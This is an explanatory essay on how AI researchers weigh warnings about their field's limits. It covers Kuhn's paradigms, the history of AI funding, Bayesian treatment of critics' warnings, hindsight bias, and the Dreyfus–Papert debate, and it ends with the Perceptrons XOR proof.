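# How AI Insiders Judge Warnings About the Limits of Their Own Methods

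## Paradigms, insiders and warnings about limits

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science concerned with building machines for tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as proving theorems, understanding speech or diagnosing an illness. For most of the field's history, critics have told its researchers that their methods were too weak for the job. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made that case against the first programs, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made it against early neural networks in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). A more recent warning is that the methods may work very well and that nobody knows how to make the resulting systems safe.

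Critics have often accused AI developers of dismissing warnings about the limits of their methods because their careers and incomes depend on the work. The accusation is plausible but hard to test, because some of the warnings were wrong and the people with the most at stake also tend to be the best informed. Some of the starkest warnings now come from AI companies' own staff.

### Kuhn on paradigms and puzzles

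A paradigm is the set of shared methods, model problems and standards of success that organises a research field for a time. The modern sense of the word comes from Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962) applied it to achievements that everyone in a field recognises and that researchers use, for some period, as their source of "model problems and solutions". Newton's mechanics was a paradigm in this sense. Physicists after Newton took his treatment of the planets as their model and spent more than a century extending it to vibrating strings, fluids and the planets' pull on one another.

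Kuhn thought that scientists inside a paradigm spend nearly all their time on puzzles, by which he meant problems known to have a solution. Random pieces from two jigsaw boxes would not be a puzzle in this sense, because they may have no solution. Scientists prefer problems where "only their own lack of ingenuity" stands in the way. When an attempt fails, colleagues therefore blame the scientist who made it, as they would blame a carpenter who complained about his tools.

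Kuhn used the term "anomalies" for discrepancies that resist every attempt to resolve them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* entry explains that a crisis begins when scientists lose confidence that the paradigm can deal with the especially worrying ones. Until then, they treat an anomaly as work still to be done rather than as a refutation. Even in a crisis they keep the old paradigm until they have another to replace it, because in Kuhn's view a scientist who rejects one without adopting another has stopped doing science.

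This patience is sometimes justified. For sixty years after Newton, calculations of how the moon's orbit shifts gave only half the motion that astronomers observed. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but hardly anyone listened, and in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the law was right and the mathematics was wrong. Astronomers were just as patient about a small discrepancy in the motion of Mercury, but no amount of work within Newton's theory would have removed it, and explaining it took Einstein's general relativity. In both cases scientists knew about the problem and left it for later, so their attitude does not distinguish the two.

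Kuhn traced lifelong resistance to new ideas to scientists' confidence that the older paradigm will eventually solve all its problems. He granted that this confidence can become "stubborn and pigheaded", but he also thought that detailed research would be impossible without it. If he was right, an expert may dismiss a sound warning because of her training, even with no money or reputation at risk, so a dismissal alone doesn't prove self-interest.

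Kuhn's account needs two adjustments before it fits AI. Kuhn admitted in his preface that he had said almost nothing about outside economic and social conditions, and in AI the sponsors have mattered a great deal. Early AI also may not have had a paradigm. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe rival schools gathered around charismatic leaders who could not agree on what "intelligence" meant. But Kuhn allowed that each competing school in a young science follows "something much like a paradigm", and *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses the word for the field's successive approaches. This looser sense of "paradigm" is enough for this section.

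### AI's main paradigms and who paid for them

Symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to coded rules of logic, was the first approach to dominate the field. The field began with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the workshop, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems from Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica* by using rules of thumb to narrow its search. The US Air Force had paid for nearly all of the work on the program. From the 1960s the main patron was the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), which gave a few laboratories large sums with few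 specific objectives. Researchers made equally large promises. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, quotes Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be technically able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years.

Expert systems grew out of symbolic AI, but their builders sought to capture the knowledge of one kind of specialist rather than general reasoning. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, such as a physician, and wrote down what she knew as if-then rules. The engineer then ran the rules on test cases, traced each mistake to the rule that caused it, and went back to ask her again. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the approach's chief promoter, held that a few hundred well-chosen rules could equal a good professional's judgment, as Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*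 in Communications of the ACM. The showpiece was XCON, which began with 480 rules for configuring orders of computers made by the Digital Equipment Corporation. The company estimated that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Firms, start-up investors and governments paid for much of the boom, with governments acting partly from fear of a Japanese computing programme known as the Fifth Generation. In 1983, DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years, and according to the National Research Council, total US federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

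Neural networks are as old as symbolic AI, but nobody writes their rules. A network consists of simple units joined by links with adjustable numbers, or weights, and a training procedure changes the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. According to *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025), the symbolic camp saw intelligence as reasoning with symbols, while the neural network camp saw it as learning from data. Frank Rosenblatt developed the Perceptron in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. It connected a 400-pixel camera to eight outputs through 512 weights. *Science* magazine said the machine might eventually make decisions and translate languages.

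For years afterwards neural networks had little support inside AI. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) describes symbolic researchers as having "almost undisputed control" of research money, graduate programmes and journals in the 1970s and early 1980s. They also wrote the textbooks. Haigh found that the major ones dealt entirely with symbolic methods, and that Elaine Rich's, published in 1983, dismissed neural networks in two sentences. Students who learned AI from those books had no occasion to consider the alternative. Kuhn observed something similar about physics students, who accept theories on the authority of teacher and text. The revival came mostly from outside AI. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a way to train networks with several layers by passing the errors backwards through them. Bell Labs, the research arm of a telephone company,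 used such networks to read handwritten digits, and by 1996 commercial cheque-reading machines were using them.

Companies build today's large models as neural networks. In *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh dates the turn to such networks to 2012, when Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a many-layered network running on cheap graphics processors. Researchers then kept making networks bigger and feeding them more data and computing power, a strategy they call scaling. Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning, the use of many-layered networks, won because it could use data and hardware that had become plentiful, not because of a major intellectual advance. Haigh gives more credit to new network designs. Deep learning carries the broadest promise since Simon's, that one method, made large enough, will yield ability across most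 kinds of mental work. Anthropic, a leading AI company, tells investors that to build AI is "to harness cognition itself".

As the paradigm changed, large technology firms displaced government as the strongest outside influence on the field, and private investors followed them. In June 2026, when Anthropic began the process of going public, its valuation was close to $1 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

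### Who counts as an insider

An insider is someone whose work, pay or standing depends on the paradigm being judged. The narrower term "lab insider" means someone employed by a company that builds leading AI models. Most engineers at such a company depend on the paradigm for their work, pay and standing, but other people are harder to classify.

A university researcher who studies language models on a company's computers is an insider, though not a lab insider. The company doesn't pay her, but she could not do her work without it, and Koch and Peterson expect this kind of reliance on industry to grow as more sciences build on large models. A colleague who trains small networks on the department's own machines is also an insider, though less tied to any single firm. Both would suffer in a slump. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator compares the expert systems boom with the present one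 and points out that the busts after AI booms have hit research funding as well as commercial investment.

A former employee who has kept her shares is an insider only through her pay. That tie can be strong, since a 0.001% stake in a company worth $1 trillion is worth $10 million. But no manager can now pass her over for promotion, so she faces different pressures than current employees do. If she sells the shares, her only remaining tie is any standing she still has in the field.

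Whether a rival researcher counts as an insider depends on the question. Someone who builds models at OpenAI is an insider on whether large neural networks can reason, because his work rests on the same paradigm as Anthropic's. He is a competitor, though, if the question is whether Anthropic's latest model is safe. A researcher committed to symbolic methods is an outsider to neural networks and may gain if they fall short of expectations.

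Dependence on a paradigm has to mean that a person would be worse off if it failed. A professional critic who has built a name on the failings of large models depends on them in a way, but he loses if they succeed. He is therefore an outsider, though not a neutral one. Haigh remarks of the early disputes that the boosters were wrong and "their critics were not always right".

Insiders are therefore defined by their position, whatever their opinions. Because this definition includes most of the people who know the methods from daily use, insiders and outsiders also differ in the information they have. A gap in their judgments could come from their positions or from this difference in information.

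### Capability warnings and safety warnings

A capability warning is a claim that a paradigm will be unable to do something its supporters expect. Rich's two sentences on neural networks amounted to such a warning. John McCarthy, a founder of symbolic AI, gave another when he complained that expert systems were "brittle", meaning that a small change in knowledge or practice could leave a program useless.

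A safety warning is a claim that existing methods cannot make systems built within a paradigm safe, or cannot show that they are safe. Many people who fear AI give such warnings. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he considered the risk from current models low, but worried about a future system that emerges once AI helps to build its own successors.

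Warnings about capability and warnings about danger can overlap. Koch and Peterson retell the story of a medical expert system that diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system, because nobody had written the rule connecting sex to such diseases. In a hospital, that gap in capability is a hazard. But the two kinds of warning are often separate, as with Hubinger's. His fear makes sense only if the paradigm goes on to achieve a great deal, so a person who accepts a sweeping warning about its capability has less reason to share his fear.

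Capability warnings and safety warnings also differ in what they cost an employer. A capability warning costs money if sponsors believe it. Haigh writes that early AI depended on its researchers' ability to persuade a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was near, and a company selling shares on the promise of scaling is in a similar position. A safety warning can imply praise for the technology. In the share filing that Anthropic made public in October 2026, the founders warn that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company telling investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also paired danger with power in August, when it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to Axios'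 *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's report also disclosed an internal model, which the company did not plan to release, that seemed stronger than Mythos, then the top model in its range.

Safety warnings are not necessarily advertising, since US law requires a company selling shares to disclose what could go wrong, and lawyers have good reason to be thorough. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that risks fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the length of Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, far above Meta's 15,600. Yet the second-longest in her comparison, at 50,400 words, is from the quantum computing firm Quantinuum, so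 length is a poor measure of danger. The warnings also have drawbacks for Anthropic, which itself lists regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation among the likely results if its safeguards fail to keep up with its models.

If self-interest alone determined what lab insiders believed, they would reject nearly every capability warning. Their response to safety warnings would be much harder to predict, because a lab that fears regulation has reason to play danger down, while a lab that wants to look powerful, or to look like the responsible firm in a dangerous industry, has reason to play it up. The two kinds of warning also differ under Kuhn's explanation. Insiders can easily treat a missing capability as a puzzle to solve later. They may not see the inability to show that a system is safe as a puzzle at all, and Kuhn noticed that scientists tend to reject such problems, even socially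 important ones, as another discipline's business or as too problematic to be worth the time. Evidence that insiders underrate one kind of warning is therefore only weak evidence about whether they underrate the other.

Discounting a warning means treating it as less serious than its wording suggests. People do this all the time, often with good reason. The open questions are whether AI insiders discount capability warnings, safety warnings or both more than the evidence justifies, and if so, whether the cause is their interests, their training or the way the field selects its members. How far outsiders should trust a lab's reports about its own models depends on the answers.

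## When discounting a warning is a mistake

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a researcher who discounts a warning has good reason to, has fooled herself, is hiding her doubts or is lying.

A discount is warranted when the evidence supports giving a warning little weight. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines someone resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while a person nearby describes the passing traffic. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The speaker may be honest and even right, but the listener can no longer learn anything about the cars from him.

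A biased belief can be sincere. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes an experiment in which experienced estate agents visited a house and then valued it. Their booklets were identical except for the listing price, which the researchers had randomly changed by up to 11 per cent in either direction. The listing price affected the agents' valuations, but even after being told this, they maintained that it had made no difference.

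Someone who keeps a doubt quiet may have an accurate belief, but nobody else benefits from it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that the analysts who prepare a local government's forecasts hope it will hire them again. An analyst who rightly expects a tunnel to cost twice its budget might therefore say nothing while the government approves it.

A deliberate falsehood is a statement the speaker knows to be untrue. The premier of New South Wales publicised a budget of seven million Australian dollars for the Sydney Opera House, which ended up costing 102 million. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe the budget as a figure set low to win approval before an election.

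Real cases are often hard to sort. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. Feynman suggested that the managers might have wanted to reassure the government and protect their funds, or might have sincerely believed the number, but he didn't say which was more likely.

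### What a warning is worth

Whether a discount is warranted depends heavily on how often the critic warns when nothing is wrong. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. If L stands for "the limit is real" and W for "the critic warns", then

P(L given W) = P(W given L) × P(L) ÷ [P(W given L) × P(L) + P(W given not L) × P(not L)]

Suppose an insider gives a 0.3 probability that her paradigm has a certain limit, so she expects the limit to be real in 300 of 1,000 such cases. A habitual critic warns in 90% of the cases where the limit is real and 60% of those where it is not. He therefore gives 270 sound warnings and 420 false ones, and a warning from him should raise her probability to 270/690, or 0.39. A selective critic also warns in 90% of the real cases, but in only 10% of the others. He gives 270 sound warnings and 70 false ones,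 so his warning should raise her probability to 270/340, or 0.79.

The two critics catch the same number of real limits and differ only in their false alarms. Goldman measures the weight of testimony by dividing the chance that someone would assert a claim if it were true by the chance that they would assert it if it were false. This ratio is 1.5 for the habitual critic and 9 for the selective one.

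An insider makes no mistake by barely reacting to the habitual critic. But if she reacts the same way to the selective critic, she puts the probability that his warning is sound at 0.39 when it should be 0.79. Over a long run of his warnings, she will expect about 39 in 100 to be sound, and about 79 will be. Her error is measurable, but only over many warnings.

How much a second opinion adds depends on whether it is independent. The insider's probability should rise from 0.79 to 0.97 if another selective critic reaches the same view independently, but stay at 0.79 if that critic only repeats what he heard. Goldman proves a more general version of this: agreement adds no weight when the second person is just as likely to follow the first whether the claim is true or false. The same applies to reassurance, so if a hundred engineers all learned from the same textbooks that a limit is unimportant,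 their views should not be counted as a hundred independent opinions.

The insider may have formed her estimate of how often the critic raises false alarms badly. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021), a formal paper on learning from testimony, accepts that people may reasonably rule out evidence from an unreliable source if their judgment of the source is reasonable. But it also warns that such background beliefs can block the corrections that Bayesian learning should bring. If she decides that a critic is unreliable because he keeps criticising her field, she will ignore his next warning too, and nothing he says can change her mind. To avoid this, she has to check his reliability against something other than her own opinion of the dispute, such as how his earlier predictions turned out or whether independent sources agree with him.

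### Failed forecasts and hindsight

The outcome alone doesn't show whether an insider was wrong to discount a warning. An insider who correctly gives a habitual critic's warning a probability of 0.39 will find that the limit is real in 39 of every 100 such cases. Any one of those cases, described alone, can make the insider look like an expert who wouldn't listen. Similarly, events that a well-calibrated forecaster considers 80% likely should fail to happen one time in five. Simon's 1960 forecast about machines in organisations was wrong, but that alone doesn't show whether he misread the evidence of the time, or why. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo list bad luck as a cause of forecasting errors alongside honest mistakes and deception, although they add that it is also the explanation managers typically give.

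Knowing the outcome makes a fair judgment harder. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) defines hindsight bias as the belief that an event was more predictable than it seemed before people knew about it. The standard experiments come from Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students read a short account of an event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some were first told which outcome had "really" happened, and Fischhoff varied the answer so that most of these reports were false. In all 24 comparisons, students told of an outcome gave it a higher probability than students who were not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Learning an outcome also changed which facts students thought mattered. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if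 they did not know the outcome, but they could not fully set it aside.

Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, with 890 participants, found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. Roese and Vohs count more than 800 papers that feature the bias, in settings from medical diagnosis to elections, so it would be surprising if the bias did not exist, but its size in any particular case is much less certain.

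Roese and Vohs accept that people should use what they have learned from an outcome to plan their next step. It is a mistake to use that knowledge to judge someone who had to decide without it. A reader who knows that neural networks succeeded will find it absurd that a textbook dismissed them in two sentences, just as a reader in 1975 could have found the excitement over Rosenblatt's Perceptron absurd.

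Hindsight also distorts the critics' record. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the warnings before the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." People retell the warning that came true and forget the false alarms from the same week. Without those false alarms, nobody can work out whether the sound warning deserved a 0.39 or a 0.79. A fair test of AI insiders therefore needs a complete set of warnings and replies written down before the outcome.

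### How bias could be detected

Honest errors should usually fall on both sides of the truth. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. Actual costs were higher in 86% of the projects and averaged 28% above the estimates. The paper concludes that lying best explains the pattern, but says final proof would require asking many forecasters about their intentions. That caution is right, because sincere optimism can also produce errors that lean one way. *Does Infrastructure Investment Lead to Economic Growth or Economic Fragility?* (2016) concedes that optimism and deception are often difficult to separate in practice. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that any bias is probably honest optimism in small projects that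 top managers ignore, while deception is likely to dominate in large projects under political pressure.

Forecasts can err mostly in one direction even when no forecaster is biased. If ten honest builders estimate the cost of a bridge and the lowest estimate wins the contract, the winning estimate will usually be too low. The same effect occurs in AI research wherever sponsors choose proposals by how much they promise. AI research also provides few independent tests of forecasts. Hundreds of forecasts about one paradigm may be wrong for the same reason, such as an unexpected fall in the price of computing, and they then count as closer to one error than to hundreds.

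A second kind of evidence is a double standard for welcome and unwelcome results. Feynman found several in the shuttle program. The US aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but after cracks appeared in the shuttle's engines, NASA's defenders argued that only a complete fracture should count. By that definition no engine had ever failed. Hot gas had also eroded a rubber seal in a booster rocket to a depth of a third of its radius. Since a test seal had failed only when cut three times as deep, officials claimed a "safety factor of three", although the designers had not meant the seal to erode at all. The same officials would probably not have accepted such loose reasoning from someone who wanted to delay a launch.

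But people are entitled to look harder at a surprising result. When the moon's motion did not match predictions based on Newton's law, some astronomers blamed the mathematics rather than the law, and they were right. To test for bias, a researcher can show people two studies with identical methods and opposite results and ask them to rate the methods. If the ratings differ, the results influenced them, but the difference might reflect what people expected rather than what they wanted. The test works best when people expect one result and want another, as when an engineer fears that her own design will fail.

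Pressure from above doesn't always distort people's judgment. Feynman thought the shuttle's software checking was of the highest quality, and he saw no sign of the gradual self-deception he had found elsewhere. A separate group tested the programs as if it were a customer, trying to find the developers' mistakes.

Random assignment is the cleanest way to separate the effect of an interest from differences in knowledge or in why people chose their jobs. If an experimenter assigns interests at random, as psychologists have done in laboratories, the groups start out alike and any later gap must come from the interest or from chance. But shares in AI companies are not assigned at random, and a laboratory result would not show how strongly the same pressure affects an engineer with ten years' experience. Nor would it show that she is wrong, since someone with a stake in a true claim may believe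 it for bad reasons.

The remaining test compares what people say in public with what they write in private memos, say in anonymous surveys or bet their own money on. A gap is good evidence that a person kept a doubt quiet, or lied if she publicly asserted what she privately rejected. Finding no gap rules out lying but not honest mistakes. The estate agents would have passed because they believed their valuations. The public and private views must also come from the same person. The estimates of NASA's managers and engineers differed by a factor of a thousand, but everyone involved may have said what they thought.

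### Motive and the genetic fallacy

If an insider says that a limit isn't real, her salary may seem irrelevant, because the reply should be evidence about the limit. Logicians call it a genetic fallacy to judge whether a claim is true by its source. Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* describes a related fallacy, the circumstantial *ad hominem*, in which a critic treats a belief as mistaken or unproved because its holder's circumstances probably bias her.

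The objection is correct as a point about truth. Whether a larger network can solve some problem does not depend on who has a financial stake in it. The essay *The Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of benzene. Experiments have established the molecule's ring structure so firmly that it no longer matters where the idea came from.

But most people who must decide what to believe about AI have no such experiments and must take somebody's word. Thompson Rivers University's *Fallacies of relevance* explains that an argument can be assessed on its own in a way that testimony cannot, so it is proper to question a witness's character in court. An expert's argument can become like testimony. Goldman observes that a novice often cannot check the premises or see how well they support the conclusion, and then has to judge the expert instead. He counts the expert's interests as relevant because they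 can distort even a sincere opinion.

Suppose a man would assure the public that a system has no serious limits whether or not it had any. His assurance has a likelihood ratio of 1, so by Bayes' rule a listener who began with a 0.3 probability of a serious limit should stay at 0.3. *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (2019) similarly treats the testimony of discredited witnesses as having little or no effect on belief. It would be a fallacy to conclude from the man's motive that the limit must exist.

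People tend to discount research too heavily when they suspect a conflict of interest. ConscienHealth's *Cain and Abel* (2018) describes experiments by Ralph Barnes and colleagues in which an alleged conflict damaged the credibility of research as much as factual errors or fraud did. The cardiologist Lisa Rosenbaum, whose essays The New Republic discusses, complained of an unreasonable prejudice against researchers with ties to drug companies, because a conflict does not necessarily make someone biased. In response, *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals* cites the US Institute of Medicine's definition of a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence, whether or not anyone gives in to it. The two positions are compatible, because the risk justifies some discount for people in that position as a group, in proportion to how often the influence works, without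 showing that any particular person is biased.

Critics and whistleblowers have motives too, and readers should treat them the same way. Kim Utzon, for instance, said that the published budget for the Sydney Opera House was an eighth of the real one. His father, the building's architect, had taken the blame for the overrun. That is a reason to look for the government's own papers, but not to think that Kim was wrong.

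## Outside critics and rival camps in early AI

In a November 1957 talk, Herbert Simon said the world already had "machines that think, that learn and that create". He forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics valued. By then, he said, most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or of statements about programs. Simon and Allen Newell published the talk in 1958. That year they and J. C. Shaw also wrote that existing programs needed "only moderate extrapolation" to reach the necessary problem-solving power.

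Simon's deadline passed in 1967 with no computer chess champion and no important theorem proved by a computer. Computers eventually achieved both, but chess took forty years and important theorems took longer, so Simon was right about what computers would do but badly underestimated how long it would take. Sceptics were too pessimistic. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, quoted Simon and Newell in The New York Review of Books in 1983 and called their ambition as absurd as it had been 25 years earlier. His judgment now also looks wrong, and he gave no date by which anyone could have checked it.

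### Dreyfus's case against symbolic AI

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared the forecasts with what programs could do. Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT and published the paper through the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that had also published many of Newell and Simon's reports.

Dreyfus surveyed four areas of AI. In game playing, problem solving and translation, he found that a striking early success was followed by unexpected difficulties. Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion, but the chess program of Newell, Shaw and Simon lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert doubted that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but no machine did. Five government agencies spent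 about $16 million on automatic translation and learned mainly how complicated language is. The fourth area, pattern recognition, had started late and had no easy early successes. Its programs could read hand-printed letters, but mostly by looking for features that a programmer had chosen.

Much of this evidence came from insiders. Newell admitted in 1962 that most of the problems of organising his programs remained at least partly unsolved. Anthony Oettinger, who built the first mechanical dictionary for translation, called the outlook "grim" for anyone still hoping for good, fully automatic translation. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, another translation researcher, claimed that no imaginable program could interpret "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child's lost toy box. A reader knows that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not a writing pen, and Bar-Hillel thought that people know, in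 effect, infinitely many such facts.

Dreyfus added an explanation. People avoid these difficulties, he argued, because they process information in three ways that programs lack:

- **Fringe consciousness** is awareness of things outside the centre of attention. A chess player whom Newell and Simon recorded began by noticing that a rook was undefended. Players consider fewer than 100 positions per move, so Dreyfus doubted that this one had found the rook by checking every piece in turn. The rest of the board had drawn his eye to it, and only then did he start "counting out" moves one by one.
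- **Essence/accident discrimination** is the ability to see what matters in a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon had described a program that planned proofs in logic by ignoring minor differences between formulas. But they had themselves sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before the program ran. In Dreyfus's view they had done the insightful part by hand.
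- **Ambiguity tolerance** is the ability to make a meaning only as precise as the situation requires. "Stand near me" asks a child in a crowd to press close, but it might ask a fellow scientist at Los Alamos to stand a mile away.

Dreyfus thought digital computers could not acquire these abilities, because they work on separate, fully explicit pieces of information. A machine betting on horses would never finish if it had to examine every fact that might matter. If it left some out, it would sometimes miss the decisive one, such as a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A program for deciding which facts matter would need another program to guide it, and so on without end. Since each word in a sentence helps fix the meaning of the others, a computer would have to work out what every word meant before it could work out what any of them meant.

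From this he predicted that computers could handle rote association and simple formal tasks such as checkers and elementary logic. They would make only slight progress in complex formal systems such as chess, and none in everyday activities such as using language or recognising varied patterns. Significant developments there "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known example. He wrote that the boundary was near, and that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion".

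### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, wrote a long answer to Hubert Dreyfus but never finished it. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (Papert, 1968) mixes technical corrections with personal abuse, and the corrections deserve to be considered separately.

Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, so Papert arranged for him to play Richard Greenblatt's new program at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. Dreyfus protested that he had only been describing existing programs, not making a prediction. That was a fair reading of the sentence, but he had also used the weakness of those programs as evidence that a limit was near. Papert asked why anyone should trust this kind of evidence in other areas when it had already misled Dreyfus about chess.

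Papert's most important complaint was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from small, early programs that were probably full of bugs, without asking whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. Papert joked that Dreyfus's theory had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Dreyfus had explained the success of checkers programs partly by saying that they could explore every possibility up to twenty moves ahead. Even with only five legal moves per turn, that makes 5²⁰ sequences, or about 95 trillion, and a machine checking a million every second would need three years to choose a single move.

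Papert also answered the argument about circles of meaning. In the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, the values of x and y depend on each other, yet anyone who knows school algebra can find that they are 100 and 1. Programmers routinely handled quantities that depended on one another. On the horse race, Papert replied that human bettors also overlook the jockey's quarrel. He argued that Dreyfus had required the machine to be infallible and then treated its failure as a failure to match ordinary human intelligence.

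Other corrections concerned quotations. Dreyfus quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener's remark that chess programs could match textbook moves into the middle game, and presented it as part of a myth about machine chess. He left out the next sentence, in which Wiener said that when the programs went wrong they would "go very wrong". He also mocked the cybernetics researcher Ross Ashby for his excitement about a trivial geometric proof, but cut the sentence in which Ashby praised the proof for being so simple.

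The rest of the memo was mostly about Dreyfus himself. Papert called him incompetent and irresponsible, said that a taxi driver and "my maiden Aunt Agatha" shared his opinions, and compared his comments on programs to the play of the poorest chess program. Dreyfus had hardly been polite either, since he had accused Simon of misleading readers and likened the whole field to alchemy. Papert also attributed a motive to Dreyfus, who had written that intelligent machines would be "acutely embarrassing" to phenomenologists and existentialists, on whose philosophy he drew. Readers were entitled to know this, but it had no bearing on whether translation programs worked.

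Papert called ambiguity a serious problem for programs that dealt with speech, vision or text, and said that everyone knew this "without Dreyfus". He expected an intelligent machine to need far more knowledge than any existing program had, and he thought the main obstacles were shortages of money and talented people. Papert and Dreyfus therefore agreed about much of the evidence, but Papert treated the difficulties as what Kuhn called puzzles, while Dreyfus treated them as anomalies. Newell and Simon had reported their difficulties as technical problems in particular programs, and Papert objected that Dreyfus had turned them into absolute obstacles for every possible program.

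Not all insiders sided with Papert. Oettinger, who had spent years on translation, called Dreyfus's analysis "penetrating", and Papert wondered in a footnote what Oettinger could have had in mind.

### Which of Dreyfus's claims held up

Dreyfus had combined two capability warnings. The first, that researchers in the symbolic paradigm would not capture everyday understanding in explicit rules, held up well. Success in logic and games did not carry over to ordinary language and perception, and McCarthy later complained that expert systems were brittle, as one would expect from Dreyfus's argument.

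The second warning was about digital computers in general, and later systems overturned it. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by counting out moves on a scale that Dreyfus had never considered. Neural networks running on digital hardware now translate, recognise faces and work out which meaning of "pen" is intended in "the box is in the pen".

Papert saw that Dreyfus was wrong to assume that a machine which follows exact instructions must also have exact rules for everything it recognises. Papert described a robot that could identify building blocks, using a program that consisted of instructions for moving data around. Someone who watched the robot without seeing the program might never find an exact statement of what it counted as a cube. The point applies even more strongly to a neural network, where every multiplication is explicit but nobody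 has written a rule for recognising a face.

An AI researcher in 1968 was therefore right to reject Dreyfus's warning about digital computers, but she should not have rejected his warning about rules along with it. His errors about chess and checkers made that mistake easy, because a reader who noticed them would reasonably trust him less on language. But his evidence on language came largely from Oettinger and Bar-Hillel, so readers should have judged it by the experience of those two rather than by his.

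### What *Perceptrons* proved

In 1969 Papert became a critic himself when he and Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what simple neural networks can and cannot do.

The standard example of a limit is "exclusive or", or XOR. The task is to say whether two inputs, each of them 0 or 1, are different. A single unit multiplies the inputs x₁ and x₂ by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total is greater than a threshold t. To get all four cases right, it must meet four conditions:

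| Inputs | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | 0 ≤ t |
| 1, 0 | yes | w₁ > t |
| 0, 1 | yes | w₂ > t |
| 1, 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t ≥ t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last condition. Training cannot find the right weights because they do not exist. *The Perceptron*, an article from the Indian Institute of Science, explains the same result with a picture. If the four pairs of inputs are the corners of a square, the two "yes" corners lie diagonally opposite each other, and no straight line can separate them from the two "no" corners.

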